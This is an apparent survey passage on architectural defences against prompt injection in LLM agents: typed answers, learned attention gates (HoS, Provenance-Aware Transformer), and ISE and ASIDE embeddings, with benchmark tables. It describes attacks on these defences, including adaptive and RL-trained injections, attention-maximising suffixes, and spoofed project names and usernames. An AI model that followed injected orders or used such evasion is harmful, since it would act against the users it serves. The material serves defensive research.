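If the trusted side needs a fact from W, the software can also restrict the form in which the fact arrives. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, have an isolated agent read the untrusted text and pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) or choices from a fixed list. A second agent, which takes the actions, never sees free text from outside. They built three examples:

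- A shopping agent gets two whole numbers for each product review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance, and uses the medians.
- A scheduling agent gets a list of proposed time slots. The description of the meeting goes into a variable it can't read.
- A bug-fixing agent gets the number of a file and the numbers of the lines to repair, but not the bug report.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended |
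|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The first two agents lost none of their successes, but the third lost over two thirds, because it couldn't tell from a line number alone what was wrong with the line.

Developers have to choose the types for each of these agents in advance. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses them as it works. Software replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with named placeholders. The agent can ask an isolated model a question about a placeholder and must specify the type of the answer, which may also be a date. In the mailbox example, the trusted side could ask when the windows will arrive and receive the date 12 May. The order to forward mail can't come through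 because it isn't a date.

Agents did about as well with the placeholders as without them on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, but using the placeholders cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. Some tasks on GitLab, a site for hosting code, needed free text such as a contributor's name. Nikolić and colleagues let the isolated model return a string for these tasks if the user approved it first.

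The researchers also strengthened an existing set of attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with the placeholders. The zero follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. But the design depends on every element having the right label, and when the researchers wrongly marked one element as trusted, the rate rose to 6%.

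### Counting the bits

A choice among $n$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so the limit is 1 bit for a boolean, 3 bits for an eight-way choice, and about 8.5 bits for a date within a known year. If the isolated model may also reply that it can't tell, the eight-way choice becomes nine-way and the limit rises to 3.17 bits.

The same limit applies to the trusted side's behaviour. If its random choices and everything else are held fixed, its actions depend on W only through the answers. One boolean lets the outsider select between two courses of action, an eight-way choice among eight, and ten booleans among 1,024. Unlike GIF's guarantee, this one covers every text the outsider could send.

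FIDES can include this limit in its labels by pairing the trust level with a type. A policy could then let an untrusted boolean influence a tool call but reject an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent creates a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request, a decision that depends on one boolean. They left typed labels out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them.

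The bits add up over many answers. Nikolić and colleagues allow at most five questions per page element and ten options per choice, so five multiple-choice questions carry up to 16.6 bits. They don't limit the options for dates. A date between the years 1 and 9999 carries 21.8 bits, and five carry 109, enough in principle to spell a short web address. The scheduling agent's week has 63 one-hour slots, so a list of any combination of them carries 63 bits.

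Such answers could act as instructions only if an agent decoded them, which it has no reason to do. But the safety of long answers then depends on an assumption about the model's behaviour, whereas with a single boolean the designer can check both outcomes by hand.

### A false answer can be enough

The number of bits doesn't limit the harm, because one bit can determine whether an invoice is paid or, as in the earlier example, whether a fitter is booked.

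Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could set every answer from the isolated model. Most of the attacks it found only wasted the agent's time, but two kinds affected security.

In the first, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a code project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see project names, so it goes down the list and uses the isolated model to check whether each project is named "dotfiles". The attacker has planted a project near the top, and the isolated model returns a false yes for it. The agent stops there and invites Marko to the wrong project.

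In the second, the user wants to add "stefan01" as a developer. The attacker has registered a name such as "stefan_i_am_the_right_person", which appears in the search results. If the isolated model wrongly confirms this name, the attacker gains access to the user's project.

Both attacks require the attacker to guess the user's task in advance. A real attacker would also have to fool the isolated model using only a project name or username, which is harder than setting its answers directly. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. They also suggest user confirmation and separate policies for sensitive actions.

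When the agent combines many answers, it helps to have the isolated model read each text separately. An instruction hidden in one product review can then falsify only that review's score, so the median score hardly changes. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews are honest, and acknowledge that their method doesn't stop misinformation. Their example is an agent that trades shares based on social media, which someone could mislead by posting many negative comments about a company without including any instructions.

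## Learned gates between channels

Typed answers work only if the developer or the agent can specify the form of each answer before anything reads W. A soft gate doesn't require this. Every position can read the outsider's email, but the model reduces the attention weights on it to try to let the delivery date through while blocking the order to forward mail. Two designs from autumn 2026 use learned gates. Heads of Security (HoS), by Shilov and colleagues, gives each attention head its own gates, while the Provenance-Aware Transformer, by Zhang and colleagues, applies one set of gates to all heads.

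### What a gate does to the weights

HoS adds one number to each attention score before the softmax. When position $i$, in channel $c_i$, reads position $j$, in channel $c_j$, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})\right), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The softmax exponentiates every score, so adding $\log\sigma(g)$ to a score multiplies the corresponding weight by $\sigma(g)$ before normalisation. This factor, the gate, lies strictly between 0 and 1. If every token a position reads has the same gate, the factor cancels out in the normalisation, so only the relative sizes of the gates matter.

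If a position in G gives equal scores to one trusted token and one token from W, each gets 50% of the attention without a gate. A gate of 0.1 on W reduces its share to $0.1/(1+0.1)$, or 9%. But if the outsider finds a token that scores $\ln 10$ (about 2.3) higher than the trusted token, the exponential multiplies its weight by ten and W's share returns to 50%. If the token scores 5 higher, W gets 94%.

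Adding W tokens has the same effect as raising their scores. Ten W tokens that each score as high as the trusted token also together get 50% of the attention, despite the gate.

### How large a finite bias would have to be

The same arithmetic gives a general limit. Let the bias on untrusted tokens be $-\delta$, let $N$ be their number, and let $A$ be the most by which any of them can outscore the best trusted token. Their combined share of the attention is then at most

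$$N e^{A-\delta}.$$

*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of how transformers learn cellular automata, proves the underlying bound for any softmax. To keep the share below $\varepsilon$, a designer needs $\delta \ge A + \ln(N/\varepsilon)$. For an email of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, $\ln(N/\varepsilon)$ is about 13.8. If the outsider can also raise its score by $A = 20$ points, $\delta$ must be at least 33.8.

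In any fixed model, $A$ is finite, because normalisation limits the size of the state from which the model computes a query or key, and a learned matrix can stretch that state only by a limited factor. But the resulting upper limit may be far above the scores that ordinary text produces, and neither HoS nor the Provenance-Aware Transformer uses such a limit to set its gates.

Measured scores are a poor substitute for a guaranteed upper limit, because an attacker can search for text that scores outside the measured range. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) assumes a limit that agrees with its measurements, and uses it to explain how a mild advantage in score becomes a much larger gap in attention. The attack in *May I have your Attention?* (2025) directly maximises the attention that a model gives to the injected string. *Auditing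 Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that as its optimised suffixes improved, the model's attention moved steadily from the user's prompt to the injection. Both targeted models defended by fine-tuning, but a constant gate does not stop an attacker from gaining influence in this way.

A small share in one step also doesn't guarantee a small effect on the reply, because later layers can amplify a slight difference.

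A large enough finite bias becomes a hard mask because computers round very small numbers to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^x$ rounds to exactly zero once $x$ is below about −104. Software subtracts the highest score before exponentiating, so a token more than about 104 points below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) shows this kind of underflow in ALiBi, a method that tells a model how far apart two tokens are by lowering their score in proportion to the distance. With a slope of 0.5, a token 250 positions back loses 125 points, so its weight is zero unless its score before the penalty is unusually high.

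If $\delta$ exceeded $A + 104$ in every layer and head, the earlier induction proof would apply. A bias of minus a billion would be large enough for any realistic score. The gates in HoS are much weaker. Training starts each $g$ at 1 and takes 256 steps for GPT-OSS-20B. Each step usually changes $g$ by no more than about the learning rate, which declines during the run. At the highest rate tried, 0.1, $g$ could therefore fall to roughly −12. This would divide a weight by about 160,000, similar to the soft mask under which Gupta still measured a few successful attacks.

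### Nine gates for every head

HoS has three channels: trusted, untrusted and template (for the chat template's markers). Each head needs nine gates, one for each pairing of a channel that reads with a channel that is read. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so it needs 46,080 trained parameters. GPT-OSS-20B needs 18,432, including gates for a built-in attention sink. The original weights stay frozen. SecAlign, the fine-tuning defence used as the main comparison, trains 349 million parameters for Llama-3.3-70B.

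With separate gates, a head that matters for following instructions can almost stop reading W, while one that copies facts reads it as before. Training determines which heads do what, using pairs of responses to requests whose untrusted text contains an injected order. The preferred response carries out the user's request, and the rejected one carries out the injected order. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Shilov and colleagues took both the method and the data from SecAlign, so the two defences differ mainly in what training is allowed to change.

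Most heads ended up attending less to untrusted text relative to trusted text, but a minority ended up attending more. In Llama, the largest changes are in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80.

In the mailbox, S, U, U2 and G are trusted and W is untrusted. U2 and G can still read W through the gates, which reduce only direct reads. HoS has no counterpart to the low-water mark, so any text G writes using information from W belongs to the trusted channel, and later positions read it at full strength.

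### Attacks trained against the gates

Shilov and colleagues tested HoS with the reinforcement-learning attacker that did well against GPT-5.6-Luna. They trained a separate attacker against each version of a model and tried every attacker on every version, using 100 goals kept out of training. An attack succeeded if the model's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker against each version.

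| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

HoS was much harder to attack than SecAlign in every comparison, but its headline attack success rate of 10% depends on longer reasoning. At low reasoning effort, the rate is 36%, close to GPT-5.6-Luna's 40% at the same setting.

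The low rates may also partly reflect a failure to train good attackers. Reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from, and the attacker trained against HoS at medium effort succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts. The one trained against HoS on Llama never succeeded. The strongest attacker against HoS at medium effort was trained against SecAlign and wrote long injections that repeated the order many times. At low effort, the attacker trained against HoS succeeded in 40% of its attempts and was the strongest.

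In a second test, the attacker had the model's weights and gates and could calculate which changes to the text made the harmful tool call more likely. Shilov and colleagues started from a strong published attack and had GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, rewrite it over 50 rounds to break HoS on GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen version adds 120 optimised tokens to the injection. Using it to break half the examples took 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation with HoS as with either the undefended model or SecAlign.

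HoS increases the computation an attacker needs by a factor of about three, but it doesn't stop most attacks. With the full computing budget, the attack broke 90% of the examples from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls, when run against HoS, compared with 95% for the undefended model and 100% for SecAlign. These rates count an example as broken if any text found during the attack worked. If only the attacker's final choice of text counts, the rate against HoS was 84%.

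Before the same attack was adapted to HoS, it had broken only 2% of those examples with HoS and 31% without it. Judged by that test alone, the gates would have seemed to almost eliminate the problem.

Attacking Llama takes more resources, so that test covered just 20 examples. The attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with HoS. The sample is too small to rank the two defences.

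### Does the model still do its job?

Researchers often put a few worked examples before a test question to show the model what kind of answer they want. SecAlign did very badly on Llama when all of this text was in a single trusted message, an odd weakness that HoS avoids. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

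| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 93.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.7 | 2.0 | 93.2 |
| MMLU, five examples | 82.8 | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |

The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Its MMLU score recovered to 81.7% when Shilov and colleagues put each example in its own turn of the conversation. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar shortcut. When given prompts made of five harmless questions, models fine-tuned against injection became less responsive to the later ones. These models learned to respond less to later text because the injection usually came after the real request in their training data.

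HoS was very unlikely to fail this test because all the content was trusted. The gates on untrusted text therefore did nothing, and only the gates involving template markers could change the output. The results are good evidence that HoS has little effect on answers to ordinary questions, but they don't show how well the model processes text that the gates restrict.

A test with three-turn conversations comes closer. Each turn had its own task, and one turn also included untrusted material that its task needed. With HoS, Llama completed nearly all the tasks, as it did without a defence. When the second turn included the untrusted material, SecAlign completed 43% of the tasks in that turn. In one conversation, the user first asked about Thai food and then asked how to make chocolate chip cookies. SecAlign gave a recipe for pad thai, and it went back to that recipe when the user asked about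 something else.

Agents depend more heavily on untrusted text, because they get nearly all their information from tool outputs. The next table shows results for Llama on AgentDojo, AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks) and WASP (web browsing). The task columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Benchmark | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, SecAlign | Tasks, HoS | ASR, undefended | ASR, SecAlign | ASR, HoS |
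|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| WASP | 66.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

HoS had the lowest attack success rate each time, but it cut the number of tasks completed on AgentDyn by nearly half. That is a loss of about nine tasks, since the benchmark has only 60 without attacks. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because completion also fell from 30.9% to 18.4% in the much larger set of runs with attacks. SecAlign completed more AgentDyn tasks than HoS but had a higher attack success rate there.

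A higher learning rate in training moves the gates further, and GPT-OSS-20B then resists more attacks but completes fewer tasks. The version with the 10% result was trained at the highest rate. Without an attack, it completed 41.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 55.0% for the version trained at the lowest rate and 58.3% for the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues don't report results of the reinforcement-learning attacks separately for the versions trained at lower rates, so it's unclear how well those versions resist such attacks.

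A low attack success rate on these benchmarks can also be misleading. SecAlign's own evaluation gave a rate of 0.5% on InjecAgent. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced its format, at least 90% of the model's outputs on the held-out cases were invalid, mostly because it only repeated the user's tool call. The evaluation counted each invalid output as a failed attack. Because a model can get a low attack success rate by failing to act at all, the rate needs to be reported with a measure of completed tasks.

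### Ignoring an order and reporting it

A secretary who found the order to forward mail in W would ideally refuse it and warn the owner. HoS makes the warning less likely. Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, then switched off the gates on some heads to find out what each group of heads contributed.

| Gates switched on | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
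|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only on heads that shift away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only on heads that shift toward untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All (HoS) | 0.37% | 3.11% |

With all gates on, the model flagged less than a third as many injections as before. Gating only the second group of heads raised detection to 28.2% and kept the rate of sent emails as low as the full set did. The higher detection rate supports the idea that some heads help the model recognise an attack by reading more of it. But all four email rates are under 1%, and these were existing attacks, so the results don't show that an operator could drop the other gates. Training rewarded only the response that did the user's task, whether or not it mentioned the injection.

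### Turning down every head alike

If reading less of W protects the model, a single gate for all heads might be enough. Shilov and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B without training. They set the gate logit to 0 for trusted text and to a fixed value $u$ for untrusted text, in every head and layer. At $u=-3$, an untrusted token's weight relative to a trusted token's falls to about 0.09 of its normal size, close to the gate in the worked example. The table gives results under attack.

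| Gates | Relative weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Uniform, $u=-2$ | 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Uniform, $u=-3$ | 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, $u=-4$ | 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| HoS, lowest learning rate | varies | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
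| HoS, highest learning rate | varies | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

Uniform gates work to some extent. At $u=-2$ the model even completes more tasks than the undefended one, presumably because fewer injections distract it. But when the uniform gate is strong enough to stop nearly all attacks, the model can barely do its tasks.

Learned gates give a better trade-off, and they seem to need smaller reductions in attention. By the earlier estimate of how far the optimiser can change a parameter, a gate trained at the lowest learning rate can reduce attention to untrusted text, relative to trusted text, by only about half. If this rough estimate is right, small changes in well-chosen heads stopped more attacks than cutting attention to untrusted text to a quarter in every head.

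The comparison is somewhat unfair to uniform gates because they also applied when W's own tokens attended to one another, which may have made the email harder to understand. Applying a uniform gate only to attention from trusted positions would better test whether heads need to be gated individually.

### One set of gates and two rounds of training

The Provenance-Aware Transformer uses the same bias in every head and every layer. Its four channels, called rings, are the system prompt (Ring 0), the assistant's own text (Ring 1), the user's text along with other permitted content (Ring 2), and untrusted external content (Ring 3). A matrix $B$ of sixteen numbers adjusts the scores:

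$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,r_j},$$

where $r_i$ is the ring of the token at position $i$. At the start of the second round of training, $B_{1,3}$ and $B_{2,3}$ equal $-\delta$ and the other entries are zero. The assistant's and the user's tokens therefore read external text less. Zhang and colleagues say that $\delta$ is much larger than zero but give no number, and training may change all sixteen entries.

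The model also adds a learned vector for each ring to the embeddings of that ring's tokens. It multiplies this vector by a learned scale, initially 0.1, so that the vector still has an effect after later normalisation.

Unlike HoS, the design retrains the model itself. The first round uses about 105,000 examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Two extra terms in the training objective push the vectors for Rings 0 and 2 to point in different directions and make the Ring 0 vector longer. The paper presents these terms as helping to enforce the suppression policy, but they involve neither $B$ nor Ring 3, so they don't stop training from weakening the bias.

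The second round uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected order. Only the injected order is labeled Ring 3, and the correct response is the same with or without it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with eleven other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, from *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), trains a small detector to identify injected tokens from attention patterns, then deletes those tokens before the model answers. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences. Of the four sets, only SEP resembles the training data.

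| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters around external text | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-based detector (Zhong and colleagues) | 5.5% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| Same fine-tuning without rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

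For detectors, the rate is instead the share of injections that the detector missed, whether or not the model would have obeyed them. One detector therefore has a rate of 53.8% on PI-Attack, more than twice the rate with no defence.

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, which gets close to the full design even without rings. The rings matter more on unfamiliar attacks, but the rates reported for the fine-tuned models on DataSentinel are consistent with a total of 58 attacks. The 8.6-point gap is therefore five attacks, and zero successes in 58 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The evidence is stronger for Mistral-7B on the much larger PI-Attack set, where fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 17.8% and the full design reduced it to 0.03%.

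### A model that leans on the bias

Zhang and colleagues also tested the design without the first round of training. Attacks still failed, but the answers got much worse. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, a judge preferred the Llama version's answers to the original model's 28.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the full design.

Setting $B$ to zero in the finished Llama model raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 72.0% on SEP and from 0% to 89.7% on DataSentinel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias is the main thing suppressing injections. This is right for the finished model, but a model fine-tuned without any ring components had attack success rates of 0.8% and 8.6% on the same tests. A model can therefore learn to resist most of these attacks without the bias, but apparently doesn't need to if the bias is present during training.

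The stripped model also follows injected orders much more often than the original, undefended Llama, which followed them 32.5% and 24.1% of the time. If the software put W in Ring 2 by mistake, the bias would not apply, and the model might follow the outsider's order more readily than the undefended Llama would. The experiment doesn't reproduce a labelling error exactly, because it kept the Ring 3 vector in the embeddings.

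In the white-box tests, Zhang and colleagues optimised attack text against the Llama model for 2,000 steps. The GCG attack succeeded 50.7% of the time without a defence, 3.2% after fine-tuning alone and 1.4% with the full design. The corresponding rates for the other attack, Neural Exec, are 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6% in the table, but the text below it gives a drop from 47.8% to 0.9%.

The attackers had an easier job against HoS, so its 90% is not directly comparable with these much better rates. They optimised a separate text for every example and rewrote the attack over 50 rounds to suit the defence. Before this adaptation, the attack broke only 2% of the InjecAgent examples. Zhang and colleagues used existing attacks and looked for one text that would work on many examples.

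The wording of the text affects each token's key, and so the score to which the model adds $B$. As long as the resulting weight isn't exactly zero, the reply depends on the text and an attacker has a gradient to follow. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that there is no gradient because no wording can change a token's ring. The gradient may be tiny when the bias is large, which makes the usual attacks slow, but attackers can get around that by optimising with a weaker bias and then testing the result with the real one. One variant of Shilov and colleagues' search used a substitute gradient for the gates. It came closest to the target text on average but produced no working tool calls.

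### Nothing to read in Ring 3

None of the utility tests required the Provenance-Aware Transformer to use text in Ring 3. AlpacaEval consists of requests with no external documents. In the SEP data, the information needed for the answer is in Ring 2. Another test put jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content) into Ring 3. The jailbreaks' success rate was 0%, but the model only had to ignore them and do the benign task from the other rings.

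Deleting every Ring 3 token before the model ran would do at least as well on all these tests. It would also leave the original model's answers on AlpacaEval unchanged, whereas the full design fell to 42.7% with Mistral-7B (50% means parity). Zhang and colleagues didn't compare against deletion.

In the mailbox, all of W would be in Ring 3 under the default policy. We don't know whether the assistant could still find the date there. The experiments with uniform gates give some reason to doubt it, since GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its ability to use tool outputs when all heads shared a bias that was still far too weak to resemble a hard mask. Retraining might help a model cope with a shared bias, but no task in the second round of training requires information from Ring 3.

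### "Architectural level defense guarantee"

Zhang and colleagues write that the bias matrix separates untrusted sources from the others at a "physical level" and provides an "architectural level defense guarantee". The architecture guarantees only that the model adds $B_{r_i,r_j}$ to every score, regardless of the text. With a finite bias, W keeps a positive weight in exact arithmetic, and the size of that weight depends on the outsider's wording. Training determines the value of the bias.

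Their formal goal is also weaker than non-interference. It allows Ring 3 tokens to influence the output, as long as the output doesn't reflect them as instructions. An assistant needs this to report a date from W, but the paper gives no mathematical test for when influence counts as an instruction, and offers no proof. As with HoS, the evidence is the measured attack success rates. Shilov and colleagues are more careful, and state that no finite evaluation can establish security.

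A designer could give the Provenance-Aware Transformer a real guarantee by replacing $B_{1,3}$ and $B_{2,3}$ with minus infinity. Because the matrix applies in all layers and heads, the induction proof would then cover Rings 0 to 2, as long as the system prompt comes first. If a developer's software added a Ring 0 reminder after W, the reminder's tokens could attend freely to W and pass its information to later tokens, so $B_{0,3}$ would have to be minus infinity as well. The software would also have to meet the conditions on caches, recurrent layers and expert routing. The model would then pass Russinovich's test, which requires the attention weight from outside the span to be exactly zero and so fails any gate that leaves some weight.

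This change would not alter the AlpacaEval scores, since those prompts contain no Ring 3 tokens for the new entries to affect. HoS cannot be converted in the same way. Closing all its gates on untrusted text would also give a guarantee, but it would remove the reading heads that let the assistant answer "12 May".

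## Marking the type in the embedding, and using separate encoders

Gates change how much information passes from one token to another. Other defences change the token embeddings, so that a word in the outsider's email enters the model as a different vector from the same word in the owner's request. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by also adding a learned vector for each ring to the embeddings. Adding a vector is the older idea, and researchers have also tested it without restricting attention.

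### Adding a vector for the source

In a standard model, the word "forward" has the same embedding in U and in W. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed a second lookup table (ISE) with one row for each source. The vector that enters the first layer at position $m$ is then

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m],$$

where $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is its source: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user, 2 for external data and 3 for the model's own output. Each row is as long as an embedding, so the table adds only 16,384 numbers to Llama-3-8B. The idea comes from BERT, an earlier language model that used such vectors to distinguish the first of two sentences from the second.

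Wu and colleagues point out that chat-template markers indicate the source with only a few tokens, so the signal may fade over a long document, and that an attacker can copy the markers. The segment vector is present at every position and doesn't correspond to any token, so nothing the outsider writes in W can produce it.

The researchers trained the embedding table together with the rest of the model. On Llama-2-13B, they tested four types of attack that instruct the model to print "hacked". The results table shows their results converted to average attack success rates.

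| Training data | Position of the order | Delimiters only | With ISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | End of the data | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary requests | Beginning and end | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Including injected orders | End of the data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Including injected orders | Beginning and end | 17.1% | 9.7% |

Training on injected instructions made a much bigger difference than the segment vector. The vector still helped when the attacks differed from those in training, as in the last row. For the model trained on ordinary requests, the hardest attack was a forged answer to the user's request followed by a new instruction. It succeeded 92.8% of the time with delimiters and 59.6% with ISE.

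A second set of tests on Llama-3-8B also covered jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. Average robustness rose by up to 18.7 percentage points. But the model that best resisted extraction was one of the weaker ones at following instructions. According to Wu and colleagues, it sometimes printed only part of the system prompt, which counted as a failed attack.

They tested only single-turn conversations, and acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

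### Rotating the embedding by 90 degrees

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses two roles, instruction and data. It leaves instruction embeddings unchanged and rotates data embeddings before the first layer. The rotation splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, which preserves the vector's length. Each pair contributes $-ab + ba = 0$ to the dot product of the old and new vectors, so the data version of every word is perpendicular to its instruction version. The rotation has no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to handle the rotated tokens.

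Zverev and colleagues tried eight rotation angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees gave the best separation. An angle of 180 degrees places the two versions of a word further apart but worked less well.

The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary requests, none of them attacks. The comparison models had the same training, with special delimiters and a prompt that explained which part was data. To get the separation score, the researchers put an unrelated instruction in the input, once in the instruction part and once in the data part. A model scores highly if it follows the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. The table shows this score for four of the models, along with the success rate of the "hacked" attacks that put their instruction at the end of the data.

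| Model | Separation, delimiters | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | ASR, delimiters | ASR, ISE | ASR, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |

The second row conflicts with the earlier results for ISE. Both teams trained Llama-2-13B on versions of the same public dataset and used the same types of attack. Wu and colleagues found that ISE reduced the attack success rate by almost 16 points, while Zverev and colleagues found a reduction of about one point. Some of the difference may come from the added prompt in the second comparison, but the benefit of ISE without adversarial training depends on the setup.

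ASIDE's results also vary by attack and model. On BIPIA, another benchmark of indirect injections, the average success rate for attacks in ordinary text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the rate fell for all six models. For "hacked" attacks at both the beginning and end of the data, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of this drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models went from 50.2% to 49.4%. Qwen3's improvement is hard to measure precisely because its rate without ASIDE had a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs.

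Mistral had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but the share of the test's instructions that it carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle test, since Mistral did slightly better than before on AlpacaEval.

### Rotated text and tool use

Shilov and colleagues also tested ASIDE as a baseline for HoS. They retrained GPT-OSS-20B with the rotation applied to outside text, such as tool outputs. The table shows task completion without attacks, except for LLMail, an email-summary benchmark in which every case contains an attack.

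| Benchmark | Undefended | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 66.3% | 9.5% |
| AgentDyn | 58.3% | 0% |
| WASP | 56.2% | 15.7% |
| LLMail | 96.1% | 1.0% |

No attack on ASIDE succeeded on any of the four benchmarks, but a model that can't carry out tasks is also hard to exploit. The paper describes ASIDE's utility as near zero on every benchmark except AgentDojo, though on WASP this is true only under attack, when the model completed 0.95% of tasks.

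In 79 of the 95 AgentDojo tasks, the model never got a tool output. When asked to do everything on a user's to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list, then stopped. It also misread emails, for example summarising a request for a proposal for a series of marketing videos as a request for an analysis of tax credits.

Zverev and colleagues built ASIDE for single-turn requests and tested it on models without earlier instruction training, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to reason and call tools. This difference could have put ASIDE at a disadvantage, so Shilov and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the training answers to include reasoning. They tried eight versions of ASIDE, varying the data, the training method, how many weights to train, and whether to also rotate the assistant's own text. None completed more than 10.5% of AgentDojo tasks. Three of the paper's authors had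 also worked on *ASIDE*, which makes a careless adaptation less likely.

Shilov and colleagues trained the same kind of small adapter on the same rewritten data with and without rotating outside text, which isolates the effect of the rotation. The model still completed 64.2% of AgentDojo tasks without the rotation, but 8.4% with it.

However, most failures in the selected version came before any tool had returned a result, when the input contained no rotated tokens. Training with rotation must therefore have caused these failures, presumably because learning to read rotated text changed weights that the model also used to call tools. Likewise, accuracy on MMLU-Pro with five examples fell from 68.3% to 52.1%, although all the text was trusted and therefore unrotated.

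Training on agent tasks might prevent this, but all eight versions were trained only on single-turn requests. In a single-turn test, the selected version worked as intended. It followed 8.7% of instructions placed in data, compared with 71.3% for the original model, and still completed most of the legitimate requests.

### Why a mark is not a barrier

The rotation gives later layers a clear signal of where each token came from. Zverev and colleagues checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the state at one position whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. In half the examples, they replaced the data with a real instruction so the probe couldn't rely on wording alone.

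On Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, the probe was 100% accurate directly after the embedding step, and it stayed more accurate in later layers than with any other design. With ISE, it also began at 100% but later fell to roughly the accuracy it had on the model with delimiters.

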